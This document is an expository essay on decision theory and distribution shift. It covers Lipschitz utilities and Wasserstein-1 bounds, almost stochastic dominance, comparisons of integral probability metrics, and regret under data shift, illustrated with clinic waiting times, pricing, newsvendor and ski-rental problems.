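### Preferences that violate the axiom

A patient who cares only about being seen within 30 minutes violates the axiom. Let p be a certain wait of 20 minutes and q a certain wait of 40. Mix p with a wait p′ of slightly over 30 minutes, and q with a wait q′ of exactly 30, giving p′ and q′ probability λ in their mixtures. The chance of being seen in time is 1 − λ in the first mixture and λ in the second, so the patient's preference reverses at λ = 1/2, however close p′ and q′ are. But as p′ approaches q′, K/(K + W1(p′, q′)) approaches 1 for any fixed K, and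 the axiom then forbids a reversal at 1/2, so no K satisfies it.

This patient also violates classical continuity, but a person whose utility for money is √x, on amounts from 0 to 1 pound, violates only the new axiom. Let p be 1 pound for certain and q be 0 pounds for certain. Mix p with 0 pounds and q with a small amount t, giving the mixed-in amounts weight λ. The preference reverses at λ = 1/(1 + √t), which the axiom allows only if K ≤ √t. Since t can be arbitrarily small, again no K works.

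No experiment could settle whether real people satisfy the axiom, because it concerns arbitrarily small distances, and Ok and Weaver concede that nobody can test an axiom of this type in real life. In practice there are also only finitely many outcomes, because clinics record waits in whole minutes, and every utility on finitely many outcomes is Lipschitz. The utility for the 30-minute target has L = 1 per minute, since it drops by 1 between 30 and 31 minutes. The bound therefore allows expected utility to change by as much as W1 in minutes. This utility never varies by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once the shift reaches one minute. Since L always exists for recorded data, what matters is whether it is small enough to give a useful bound for the shift at hand.

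### Who chooses the distance

Changing the metric can make any utility Lipschitz. If the distance between x and y is |u(x) − u(y)|, with outcomes of equal utility treated as the same outcome, then u has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, even if it is a pass/fail threshold.

However, this distance makes the bound pointless, because W1 then compares the two distributions of utility. For the 30-minute target, W1 equals the change in the share of patients seen on time, which is exactly the change in expected utility. To calculate the bound, you would already need to know the change you wanted to bound. So the Lipschitz assumption is only informative if the metric is not derived from u.

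Ok and Weaver suggest reading d(x, y) as a measure of how similar two outcomes are, which leaves open who judges the similarity. If the patients judge it by how much they mind the difference, the argument is circular again. If an analyst uses minutes because the clinic's records are in minutes, the assumption is a real claim about patients, and it is false for patients who have a train to catch.

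Choosing the metric takes both patients, who know which differences matter to them, and analysts, who know which differences the data can measure. L can be huge if the metric ignores the patients, and W1 can be impossible to estimate if it ignores the data. It also seems wise to fix the metric before anyone calculates the guarantee. Otherwise an analyst could make W1 look small by shrinking distances in whichever direction the two populations differ most. L should then increase to compensate, but L is often just an assumption, so nobody may notice that it should have changed.

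When a decision affects several people, they can share a metric and still have different values of L. Light (2026) builds such a metric from a list of performance measures, called scores, in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*. The distance between two outcomes is the weighted sum of the differences in their scores. People then have to agree on the list and the weights, but not on a utility function. This seems a reasonable compromise for a clinic, where staff and patients could agree that waiting time, cost and repeat visits all matter without agreeing on how much each matters at every level.

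### First-order stochastic dominance

L and W1 limit how much expected utility can change, but to determine which of two distributions is better, we also need to know which direction of change is an improvement. Suppose that outcomes are numbers and that more is better.

A distribution q has first-order stochastic dominance over p if, for every level t, the probability of getting more than t is at least as high under q as under p. Equivalently, everyone with an increasing utility finds q at least as good as p. By a 1965 theorem of Strassen, this is also equivalent to the existence of a coupling that turns p into q without moving any probability downwards. If shorter waits are better, the clinic's first site dominates its second, because the coupling from the first to the second only lengthens waits, so every patient who dislikes waiting finds the first site at least as good.

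Ok and Weaver show that this ordering, which ranks q higher only when q does at least as well at every threshold, satisfies their axiom, although a preference based on one particular threshold violates it. The ordering satisfies the axiom because we can replace the threshold at t with steep ramps that rise from 0 to 1 between t and t + 1/n. Each ramp is Lipschitz with L = n, and the family of all ramps gives the same ordering.

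Such agreement is rare. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare one dollar for certain with a gamble that has a 99% chance of a million dollars and a 1% chance of nothing. They expect everyone to choose the gamble, but it does not dominate the dollar because it can pay less. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, point out that one multivariate normal distribution can dominate another only if their covariance matrices are identical. Light compares two groups of e-commerce sellers, chosen so that one had a much better delivery record. That group later has the better average on every measure of service, but it does not dominate the other because it does slightly worse in a small part of the distribution of one measure, the carrier's transit time.

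In the million-dollar example, the person who disagrees has the utility min(x, 1), which values the first dollar and nothing beyond it. This utility is Lipschitz with L = 1, so ruling out the disagreement requires a lower limit on the slope of utility as well as an upper one.

### Almost stochastic dominance

Almost stochastic dominance considers only utilities whose slope, or marginal utility, lies between γ and 1 everywhere, for some γ between 0 and 1. The upper limit of 1 only sets the unit of utility, so the restriction is that the lowest slope must be at least γ times the highest. This reduces to first-order dominance when γ = 0, and when γ = 1 it allows only straight-line utilities, which rank distributions by their means.

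Suppose somebody can have 10 for certain, or a gamble that pays 8 with probability 0.1 and 14 with probability 0.9. The gamble does not dominate, since it can pay less than 10. Its downward part, the violation, is 0.1·2 = 0.2. Its upward part, the compensation, is 0.9·4 = 3.6. In the worst case for the gamble, utility has slope 1 below 10 and slope γ above it. The gamble then changes expected utility by

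−0.2·1 + 3.6·γ,

which is at least zero exactly when γ ≥ 0.2/3.6 = 1/18. So everybody whose marginal utility never falls below an eighteenth of its highest value should take the gamble. For the million-dollar gamble, the same calculation gives a γ of about one hundred-millionth.

For general distributions p and q, the violation depends on the coupling. Müller and Wiesel define the one-sided transport cost V as the smallest expected value of max(X − Y, 0) over all couplings of p and q. It charges for moving probability downwards and lets upward moves go free. Let Δ be the gain in the mean, E_q[x] − E_p[x]. If Δ is at least zero, and p and q differ, the smallest γ for which q almost dominates p is

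γ* = V/(Δ + V).

In the example, V = 0.2 and Δ = 13.4 − 10 = 3.4, which gives 0.2/3.6 again.

The proof uses a one-sided version of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. V equals the largest value of E_p[f] − E_q[f] over all functions f whose slope lies between 0 and 1. Every utility with slopes between γ and 1 has the form u(x) = (1−γ)·f(x) + γ·x for such an f. All these utilities favour q exactly when the most that f can lose is no more than what the straight line gains:

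(1−γ)·V ≤ γ·Δ.

Solving for γ gives the formula.

Light derived an equivalent result independently, using the ordinary W1. For any coupling, |X − Y| = 2·max(X − Y, 0) + (Y − X). Averaging this gives V = (W1 − Δ)/2, and so

γ* = (W1 − Δ)/(W1 + Δ).

In the example, W1 is 3.8 and γ* is 0.4/7.2, or 1/18. W1 and the two means determine γ*. Light's version also connects almost dominance to the basic bound. A utility with slopes between γ and 1 is a line with slope (1+γ)/2 plus a remainder with Lipschitz constant at most (1−γ)/2. Moving from p to q gains (1+γ)/2·Δ on the line and loses at most (1−γ)/2·W1 on the remainder.

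The formulas extend to outcomes with several coordinates if we weight the coordinates to put them in comparable units and then add up the differences. Müller and Wiesel use hourly sunshine in Rome and in the German city of Siegen, so each day is a point with 24 coordinates. An earlier method showed that Rome almost dominates Siegen at γ = 0.525 in 2020. The exact calculation gives values between 0.11 and 0.16 for the years 2004 to 2024, which means that many more preferences rank Rome above Siegen than the earlier figure suggested.

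### Which γ is reasonable?

Leshno and Levy use a different parameter, ε, the violation divided by the sum of the violation and the compensation. It equals γ/(1 + γ), so ε = 1/19 in the example. They say that ε is subjective and suggest finding it by experiment, raising the gamble's top prize until, say, 95% of people choose the gamble. Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch later used the choices of 400 subjects to decide which preferences to treat as economically relevant (*Economically relevant preferences for all observed epsilon*, 2010).

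An analyst can also find one person's γ by asking which bets they would accept. Someone whose utility has slopes between γ and 1 accepts an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 1/γ at any level of wealth. If γ = 1/18, the possible gain is 18. A person who would refuse that bet at some level of wealth has a smaller γ. Light notes that an analyst can use such trade-offs to find γ without working out a whole utility function, and can ask about scores instead of individual attributes.

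The restriction on slopes excludes some reasonable utilities. The logarithm, for example, is too steep near zero to have any positive γ there. Between 8 and 14, though, its lowest slope is 8/14 of its highest, far above 1/18, so a person with logarithmic utility takes the gamble.

This matters for Leshno and Levy's main application, the old debate about whether people who invest for longer should hold more stocks. In their example, the violation of stocks against bonds shrinks towards zero as the number of years grows, and they conclude that "most" long-term investors prefer stocks. But an investor with constant relative risk aversion who prefers bonds for one year also prefers them for fifty. Leshno and Levy call such utilities extreme. That may be right, but "most" then refers to a set of utility functions they chose rather than a count of investors.

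They also proposed a version for risk-averse people, which limits how sharply utility can bend. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to their theorem about it and corrects the definition. This does not affect the version with bounded slopes.

### Ratios that do not give a consistent ranking

Almost dominance is transitive for every fixed γ. If q almost dominates p and r almost dominates q, then each pair satisfies (1−γ)·V ≤ γ·Δ. The gains in the mean, Δ, add up exactly, and by the triangle inequality the one-sided cost V from p to r is at most the sum of the costs from p to q and from q to r. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives the same inequality for p and r, so r almost dominates p.

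Some other measures use squared distances. Each is the ratio of the probability-weighted squared distance of the downward moves to that of all moves, and a comparison is accepted if this ratio is below a threshold. Squared distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality, and Müller and Wiesel give an example where the resulting ranking is not transitive. The first distribution gives probability 0.2 to each of the outcomes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The second is the first with probability 0.01 moved from 10 down to 9 and 0.1 moved from 50 up to 51. The third is the second with the same 0.01 moved from 9 down to 8 and 0.1 moved from 40 up to 41.

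In each step the squared ratio is 0.01/0.11 = 1/11. From the first distribution to the third, the probability mass of 0.01 moves down by 2 and contributes 0.01 × 2² = 0.04, while the two upward moves contribute 0.1 each, so the ratio is 0.04/0.24 = 1/6. With a threshold of 1/10, the second distribution ranks above the first and the third ranks above the second, but the third does not rank above the first. With unsquared distances, γ* is 1/10 in all three comparisons.

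Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, use a transport statistic to compare models that each have several scores. Müller and Wiesel count this statistic among the ratios that can fail in this way. Such a ratio can still measure how far one model is from dominating another, but ranking many models by a cut-off on the ratio may not give a consistent order.

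### How a shift changes γ

Exact dominance can disappear after an arbitrarily small shift. If the gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 14 otherwise, it dominates a certain 10. If the lower prize falls to 9.99, the distribution moves by only 0.001 in W1, but the gamble no longer dominates. Almost dominance barely changes, since γ* rises from 0 to 0.001/3.6, or about 0.0003.

Müller and Wiesel prove this kind of robustness in general. If q almost dominates p at γ, and one of the two distributions moves by at most ε in W1, where ε is no more than the gain Δ, then

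new γ* ≤ γ + (1−γ)·ε/Δ.

The shift can increase the violation V by at most ε and reduce the gain in the mean Δ by at most ε. In the worst case, the numerator of V/(Δ + V) therefore rises by ε while the denominator stays the same.

For the gamble between 8 and 14 and a shift of ε = 0.1, the limit is (0.2 + 0.1)/3.6 = 1/12. Whether γ* gets that high depends on where the probability moves:

| Change to the gamble | Violation | Compensation | γ* |
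|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.056 |
| The lower prize falls from 8 to 7 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.083 |
| A probability of 1/60 moves from 14 to 8 | 0.233 | 3.533 | 0.066 |
| The higher prize falls from 14 to 13.89 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.057 |

All three changes move the distribution by 0.1 and lower the mean by 0.1. Only the first reaches the limit of 1/12, because all of its movement adds to the violation rather than reducing the compensation. Someone with γ = 0.07 should certainly take the original gamble, and should still take it after either of the last two changes. After the first change, whether they should take it depends on the rest of their utility function.

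If the certain 10 can also move by 0.1, the limit rises to 1/9. The limit depends on ε relative to Δ, so a comparison with a small gain in the mean is fragile even if its violation is tiny. If the gain were 0.2 instead of 3.4, a shift of 0.1 in one of the distributions could raise γ* from almost zero to about one half.

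## Other distances, and utilities that jump

The bound L·W1 does not cover a patient who cares only about a target, because that patient's utility jumps at the target. Suppose the target is to be seen within 11 minutes. Half of the patients at the clinic's first site wait longer than that, and all of the patients at the second site do, so the failure rate doubles. A much smaller shift could also double it. If every 10-minute wait at the first site grew to 11.01 minutes, all of the patients there would miss the target, but W1 would be only 0.505 minutes.

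Some other distances between distributions do limit this kind of change, but they give a much weaker guarantee for patients who mind every minute equally.

### Which distance suits which utility

Take any class F of functions and define

d_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over all f in F.

An integral probability metric d_F(P, Q) is the supremum of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over functions f in a class F. If a utility u is c ≥ 0 times some function in F, then its expected values under P and Q differ by at most c·d_F(P, Q). By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W1 is the integral probability metric for the class of functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, so the bound for a utility with Lipschitz constant L is L·W1(P, Q).

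For the total variation distance, F contains one function for each event, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Let B be the range of u, its highest value minus its lowest. Expected utility changes by at most B times the total variation distance. This is the W1 bound for a ground metric that puts any two different outcomes at distance 1, where L = B. The total variation distance between the clinic's two sites is 0.6, because the first site has 0.5 more probability at 10 minutes and 0.1 more at 20 minutes than the second.

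The Kolmogorov distance applies when outcomes are numbers. It is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, and its class F contains the functions that equal 1 up to some threshold and 0 after it. The matching property of a utility for this distance is its variation V, the total amount by which it rises and falls. Expected utility changes by at most V times the Kolmogorov distance. For the clinic, this distance is 0.5, the vertical gap between the curves from 10 to 12 minutes.

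On the line, the Kolmogorov and W1 bounds come from the same formula. For a smooth utility with slope u′,

E_P[u] − E_Q[u] = ∫ (F_Q(t) − F_P(t))·u′(t) dt.

If the slope is never steeper than L, the integral is at most L times the area between the curves, which is L·W1. If we instead replace the gap between the curves by its largest value, the integral is at most that value times V, the integral of |u′|.

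In *Beyond IID*, Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022) use a 1997 theorem of Alfred Müller to show that these classes cannot be enlarged. The functions whose expectations under any two distributions differ by at most the distance between them are exactly those with L ≤ 1 for W1, B ≤ 1 for total variation and V ≤ 1 for Kolmogorov distance.

The Dudley metric uses functions that have Lipschitz constant at most 1 and stay between −1 and 1. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (Gaunt and Li, 2022) also calls it the bounded Wasserstein distance. It equals W1 with every ground distance above 2 replaced by 2, so a long tail can't make it infinite. For the clinic, it is 0.5·2 + 0.1·2 = 1.2 if we measure waits in minutes. If we measure them in hours, it equals W1, because no two waits are more than 2 hours apart.

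The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is not an integral probability metric. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x)·ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), so expected utility changes by at most B·√(KL/2). But the KL divergence is infinite whenever Q gives any probability to an outcome that is impossible under P. Waits of 12 and 60 minutes are both new at the second site, so the divergence is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound.

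This table compares the bounds for two patients. The first patient's utility is minus the wait in minutes. The second patient's utility is 1 if the wait is at most 11 minutes and 0 otherwise. Waits run from 10 to 60 minutes, so the first patient's utility has B = V = 50.

| Distance | Value for the clinic | Bound on the change | Minus the wait | 11-minute target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 5 | L·distance | 5 | none |
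| Dudley | 1.2 | max(L, B/2)·distance | 30 | none |
| Kolmogorov | 0.5 | V·distance | 25 | 0.5 |
| Total variation | 0.6 | B·distance | 30 | 0.6 |
| Kullback–Leibler | infinite | B·√(KL/2) | none | none |
| True change | | | 5 | 0.5 |

A utility can also combine a gentle slope with a jump. Suppose a patient minds every minute of waiting and also values being seen within 11 minutes as much as avoiding 20 minutes of waiting. We can split this utility and use W1 for the slope and the Kolmogorov distance for the jump. The bound is 5 + 20·0.5 = 15, which equals the patient's loss in utility.

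Total variation distance is the better choice for a utility that goes up and down many times. For example, the utility of a patient who wants to leave just before one of six buses has V = 12 but B = 1.

### When one distance is small and another is large

If no two outcomes are further apart than D, then W1 is at most D times the total variation distance. To see why, leave in place all the probability that P and Q have in common. The amount that still has to move is the total variation distance, and none of it moves further than D. On the line, Besbes and colleagues give the chain

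W1 ≤ D·(Kolmogorov distance) ≤ D·(total variation distance).

For the clinic, D = 50 and the three numbers are 5, 25 and 30. When outcomes have no upper limit, D is infinite and the chain is useless. For example, if one patient in a thousand waits 10,000 minutes longer, total variation changes by 0.001 and W1 by 10 minutes.

In general, no such inequality holds in the other direction. If everybody waits exactly 10 minutes under P and 10.01 minutes under Q, W1 is 0.01. But the two distributions have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and their Kolmogorov distance is also 1. W1 bounds total variation only when different outcomes are at least some distance s > 0 apart, in which case total variation is at most W1/s.

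The choice of distance is partly a guess about how the data will be wrong. As Besbes and colleagues describe it, a W1 distance of ε allows every data point to be off by ε, while a Kolmogorov distance of ε allows a fraction ε of the points to be off by any amount. A slow clock at a clinic causes errors of the W1 kind, while mixing up a few patients' records causes errors of the Kolmogorov kind, which outlier-robust training is meant to handle.

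### Two populations with the same divergence

In *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, Adjaho and Christensen (2022) study treatment rules for populations outside the original experiment. They argue for W1 over the Kullback–Leibler divergence with an example about cash transfers to families with children at school. The experiment takes place in a middle-income country, with population P. One target population, Q, is in another middle-income country, and the other, Q′, is in a low-income country where most children live far from school. In a different experimental population, P′, nobody lives 10 miles from school.

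| Distance to school | P | Q | Q′ | P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 miles | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 miles | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Going from P to Q, one probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and another falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The same is true going from P to Q′. The divergence depends only on these probabilities, so for both targets it is

0.8·ln 8 − 0.1·ln 8 = 0.7·ln 8 ≈ 1.46.

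The total variation distance is also 0.7 for both. But W1 is 0.7 miles for Q, where 0.7 of the probability moves 1 mile, and 5.6 miles for Q′, where it moves 8 miles.

With P′ as the experiment, the divergences of P, Q and Q′ are all infinite, because all three have children 10 miles from school, where P′ has none. Yet P and P′ differ in just a tenth of their probability. The W1 distance from P′ is 0.9 miles to P, 1.4 miles to Q and 6.5 miles to Q′. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* reports the same problem in bounds on overfitting, which compare the models that an algorithm may return with a reference distribution chosen without the data. If the reference gives zero probability to a model that the algorithm returns, even very rarely, a bound based on divergence is useless.

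The example is convincing if what matters changes gradually with the number of miles. But for a programme that only helps children who live within a mile of school, Q is the large shift and Q′ is no shift, because the share of these children is 0.1 under both P and Q′ but 0.8 under Q. In Adjaho and Christensen's full table, the average effect of the transfer is the same in every population, since at each distance half of the children gain 30 points and half gain nothing. A large W1 therefore leaves open the possibility that the transfer works less well in the low-income country, but doesn't show that it does.

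### Learning from data that differ from the future

Besbes and colleagues work out what these differences mean for a decision-maker who relies on past data. The future outcome has distribution Q. Each past observation comes independently from its own distribution, which can be any distribution within ε of Q. The decision-maker knows neither Q nor the past distributions, but can calculate how any decision would have turned out on each past observation.

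The obvious rule is to choose the decision with the best average result on the past data. Learning theorists call this empirical risk minimisation, and operations researchers call it sample average approximation. Besbes and colleagues judge a rule by its largest expected regret over all allowed combinations of past and future distributions. They let the number of observations grow without limit, so the remaining regret comes from the shift between past and future distributions, not from a shortage of data.

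With unlimited data, a rule that doesn't depend on the sample size has at most the regret it would have if all the data came from one distribution P near Q and the decision-maker knew P exactly. This holds for W1 and the Kolmogorov distance on a bounded range of outcomes. The theorem does not apply directly to total variation, because a sample from a continuous distribution, however large, is at total variation distance 1 from that distribution. The results for total variation follow from those for the Kolmogorov distance, which is never larger than total variation.

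With little data, past distributions can do more harm if they differ from each other than if they are all the same. The proof uses a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them. In one version, buying costs 11 and trips last 5, 6 or 17 days. If the two past trips lasted 5 and 17 days, the rule with the best average is to rent for 5 days and then buy. If the next trip lasts 6 days, the skier pays 16 instead of 6. An adversary who can use a different distribution for each past trip can make this happen every time. If both past trips have to come from the same distribution, the chance of getting one of each length is at most a half.

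To find out which problems are safe, Besbes and colleagues define an approximation parameter. Let F be the class of functions that defines the distance. For each decision, try to write its utility as a weighted sum of functions in F, with an error of at most δ at every outcome. The approximation parameter λ(δ) is the smallest total of the absolute weights that is enough for every decision. A shift of ε then changes the expected utility of any decision by at most λ(δ)·ε + 2δ, where the error δ counts once under P and once under Q. By the same argument that gave 2L·W1 before,

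regret of empirical risk minimisation ≤ 2·λ(δ)·ε + 4δ, for any δ ≥ 0.

With δ = 0, λ is at most the largest L, B or V of any decision's utility, depending on the distance. When that number is infinite, allowing some error δ can help, but not if the utility jumps and the distance is W1. Sums of Lipschitz functions are continuous, and any continuous function differs from the utility by at least half the jump's height somewhere near the jump. For a pass/fail target, δ would have to be at least 1/2, so the bound would be at least 2, even though the regret can't be more than 1.

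Some utilities fall in between, because they are continuous but wiggle so much that V is infinite. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and utilities with |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ |x − y|^α, Besbes and colleagues approximate the utility by polynomials and get a regret bound of order ε^(α/(α+2)) under the Kolmogorov distance. They note that this rate isn't the best possible when α = 1. The bound ω(W1) for utilities too steep for any L also improves on it for smaller α. W1 is at most the Kolmogorov distance when outcomes are between 0 and 1, so the regret is at most 2ε^α.

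### Newsvendors, sellers and skiers

Besbes and colleagues apply this to three standard problems. The table gives the order of magnitude of the worst-case regret with unlimited data. M is the largest possible outcome and b is the price of skis.

| Problem | Rule | Kolmogorov or total variation | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | Empirical risk minimisation | Mε | ε |
| | Best possible | Mε | ε |
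| Pricing | Empirical risk minimisation | Mε | M |
| | Best possible | Mε | √(Mε) |
| Ski rental | Empirical risk minimisation | Mε | b |
| | Best possible | bε, up to a logarithm | √(bε) |

A newsvendor chooses how many papers to stock before knowing the demand, and pays one price for each missed sale and another for each unsold paper. The cost is Lipschitz in demand, with constant L equal to the larger price. The regret under W1 is therefore at most 2L·ε, however large demand can get. If the two prices are equal, no rule can guarantee a regret below L·ε, so the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation is within a factor of two of the best possible. Under the Kolmogorov distance the regret also grows with M, because demand can be off by as much as M on a fraction ε of days.

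A seller posts a price p and earns p if the product is worth at least p to the customer, and 0 otherwise. As a function of the customer's value, revenue jumps at p. Its variation is at most M, so the seller's regret is at most 2Mε under the Kolmogorov distance.

Under W1, the same rule can lose all the revenue. Suppose every past customer valued the product at exactly £50, so the best price on the past data is £50. If every future customer values it at £49.99, the W1 distance is only one penny, but the seller sells nothing. More data would not help, because the seller already knows the past distribution exactly. For any ε above zero, an adversary can make the regret as close to M as they like by putting the customers' values close to M.

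Lowering the price fixes this. Suppose p is the best price under P and the seller charges p − δ instead. A customer who would have paid p before and will not pay p − δ now must have a value that fell by more than δ. Since values move by ε on average, at most a fraction ε/δ of customers can have moved that far. Each of these lost sales costs at most M, and the discount costs at most δ on every other sale. So the seller earns at least the best revenue under P minus

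δ + M·ε/δ.

This cost is smallest at δ = √(Mε), where it is 2√(Mε). By the same argument with P and Q exchanged, the best revenue under Q exceeds the best revenue under P by at most 2√(Mε), so the total regret is at most 4√(Mε). If values go up to £100 and ε is one penny, the seller should take £1 off the price, and the regret is at most £4.

No rule can make the regret proportional to ε. Suppose again that all past customers had a value of £50, and that ε is one penny. In one possible future, nothing changes. In another, 2% of customers have a value of £49.50, which is a W1 shift of 0.02·50p = 1p. A price of £50 has a regret of 50p in the second future, and a price of £49.50 has a regret of 50p in the first. The past data are the same in both cases, so the seller can't use them to choose between the prices. Choosing between the two at random still leaves an expected regret of 25p.

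The cost in ski rental also jumps. A skier who plans to buy after x days pays rent for the days skied up to x, plus b if the trip lasts longer than x. The rent is Lipschitz with L = 1, and the only jump is the purchase price b, which is why the regret under W1 depends on b and not on M. The remedy is to add √(bε) days to the buying time chosen from the data.

Under the Kolmogorov distance, if every past trip was short, the skier may plan never to buy, and then even a small fraction of trips that last M days is very expensive. Limiting how long the skier rents removes most of this cost. So bounded variation guarantees that the regret goes to zero as ε does, but not that empirical risk minimisation is close to the best rule.

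Besbes and colleagues also mention the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If past distributions are within a divergence of ε, the regret of empirical risk minimisation is of order √ε in all three problems. The upper bound comes from Pinsker's inequality. Jumps do no special harm here because a small divergence rules out the shift from £50 to £49.99. In practice, a seller may not be able to rule out that shift.

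All these results assume that the seller knows what each past customer would have paid, but most shops only know who bought at the price they charged.

### Smoothing the threshold

The discount in the pricing problem is an example of a more general method. If a jump makes a guarantee impossible, we can ask for a guarantee about a slightly easier threshold. For any target c and any margin h > 0,

Q(wait ≤ c + h) ≥ P(wait ≤ c) − W1/h.

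The reason is the same as for the customers. If a patient met the target c and now misses c + h, their wait must have grown by more than h, and this can happen to at most a fraction W1/h of patients. At the clinic's first site everybody waits at most 20 minutes. If all we know about the second site is that W1 is 5, we can still say that at most 5/40 of its patients wait an hour or more. So at least 87.5% wait less than an hour, and the true share is 90%.

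A seller can also smooth the jump by choosing the price at random. Feng (2026), in *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing*, analyses a seller who takes the best price p on past data and subtracts an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and t. A customer's chance of buying then rises linearly from 0 to 1 as their value goes from p − t to p. Expected revenue is therefore a Lipschitz function of the customer's value, with constant at most p/t, so the ordinary W1 bound applies.

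The average discount is t/2, while a fixed discount would have to be t to give the same protection. For values between 0 and 1 and unlimited data, this lowers the upper bound on regret from 4√ε to about 3.4√ε. Feng also gives a version for n observations from different distributions, which adds at most 8/√n to the regret.

### How much probability lies near the threshold

Some targets cannot be relaxed. A hospital that must see patients within 30 minutes gets no credit for seeing one after 31, so its utility jumps at 30 minutes and is not Lipschitz. The Wasserstein-1 distance can still bound the change in expected utility if few patients have waiting times close to 30 minutes.

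Suppose that under P at most a fraction A of patients falls into any one-minute stretch of waiting time near the target, and more precisely that the density of waits there is at most A. Let Δ be the change in the share of patients who meet the target. At the target, the two cumulative curves are Δ apart. On one side of it, the gap can close by at most A per minute, because the curve of P is no steeper than A and the curve of Q never falls. So the area between the curves contains a triangle of height Δ and width Δ/A. Since the whole area is W1, we have W1 ≥ Δ²/(2A), or

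Δ ≤ √(2A·W1).

Gaunt and Li quote this inequality for a density that is at most A everywhere, but the triangle shows that this bound only needs to hold within Δ/A of the target. Only one of the two distributions has to satisfy it, and the other can be anything. This is useful in practice because data exist only for the source distribution.

Suppose that 2% of patients have waiting times in each one-minute interval around the 30-minute target. A shift of 1 minute in W1 can then change the share of patients seen on time by at most √(2·0.02·1) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The change reaches this limit if everybody who used to wait between 20 and 30 minutes now waits just over 30, because 20% of patients then wait an average of 5 minutes longer, which makes W1 equal to 1. To bring the limit down to 2 percentage points, the shift would have to be a hundred times smaller.

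The same inequality also bounds the regret of the seller who uses the best price on the past data. If the density of customers' values is at most A, the share of customers who buy at any given price changes by at most √(2A·ε), and the regret is at most 2M·√(2A·ε). The complete failure under W1 requires many customers with almost exactly the same value. This is plausible, since many people may refuse to pay more than a competitor charges. Waiting times can cluster too, because staff who work towards a 30-minute target may get many patients in at 28 or 29 minutes. A is then large near the target, where it needs to be small.

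A weaker guarantee still holds if the density has no upper limit. Gaunt and Li extend the guarantee to densities that grow without limit near some points. Feng assumes that every interval of length h has probability at most 5·h^α, for some α between 0 and 1, and bounds the Kolmogorov distance by a quantity of order W1^(α/(1+α)). This becomes the square root of W1 as α approaches 1. The exponent goes to 0 as α does, because the assumption then allows almost all of the probability to sit near a single point, and the guarantee vanishes.

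These bounds cover the worst case, and many real shifts are milder. In the central limit theorem, the W1 distance between a standardised average of n observations and the normal distribution is of order 1/√n. The square-root conversion then gives a bound of order n^(−1/4) on the Kolmogorov distance, but Gaunt and Li note that its true order is also 1/√n. A direct estimate of the change in the pass rate, when one is possible, is therefore better than a bound obtained through W1.

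### One price for two kinds of shift

A discount protects the seller against a W1 shift but raises regret under a Kolmogorov shift. Besbes and colleagues note that under a Kolmogorov shift, their discounted price has regret of order √ε, compared with order ε for the undiscounted price. The seller therefore has to know in advance which kind of shift to expect and how large it will be.

Feng studies a seller who doesn't know which kind it will be. The seller sets a budget b for the worst regret under Kolmogorov shifts of size ε, and within that budget looks for the lowest worst-case regret under W1 shifts of the same size. Values lie between 0 and 1, and b is at least 2ε, which is enough for the undiscounted price. If future values satisfy the condition with 5·h^α, the lowest regret under W1 is, up to constant factors,

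max{√ε, min{ε^(α/(1+α)), ε/b}}.

If α = 1/2, ε is one millionth and we ignore constants, the regret under W1 is about 0.01 for budgets below 0.0001, no better than without a discount. Between 0.0001 and 0.001, each doubling of the budget halves the regret. For budgets of 0.001 or more, the regret stays at about 0.001, the best any seller can do against W1 shifts.

When values have a bounded density, the undiscounted price already has a regret of order √ε under W1, but the seller cannot combine the best possible W1 guarantee with the Kolmogorov guarantee. Feng proves that if the density can be as high as 12, keeping the Kolmogorov regret within a fixed multiple of ε makes the worst regret under W1, for small shifts, at least 2.4 times that of a seller who prepares only for W1.

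## What a finite sample can establish

The bounds so far treat P, the distribution that a rule was learned on, as known. In practice a clinic has only n patient records, and the empirical distribution P_n gives each record probability 1/n. If W1(P_n, P) is at most ε, we can replace P with P_n in the basic bound by adding L·ε to it. But when the data have many coordinates, ε shrinks very slowly as n grows.

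### Covering a space with n points

Suppose P is uniform on a cube with side 1 in d dimensions, and the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. The points within r of a record fill a volume of at most (2r)^d, so at most n·(2r)^d of the probability lies within r of any record. Choose r to make this equal to 1/2. At least half of the probability is then r or more away from every record, and any coupling of P and P_n has to move it at least that far. So

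W1(P_n, P) ≥ r/2 = ¼·(2n)^(−1/d).

In ten dimensions, 1,000 records give a Wasserstein-1 distance of at least 0.117, although no two points of the cube are more than 1 apart. With a million records, the lower bound is still 0.059. Halving the bound takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data, whereas halving the typical error of an average takes only four times as much.

Richard Dudley found the rate n^(−1/d) in the late 1960s. Weed and Bach (2017) extend his results in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* and stress that the lower bound applies to every distribution on at most n points. Choosing the points carefully instead of sampling them therefore doesn't improve the rate.

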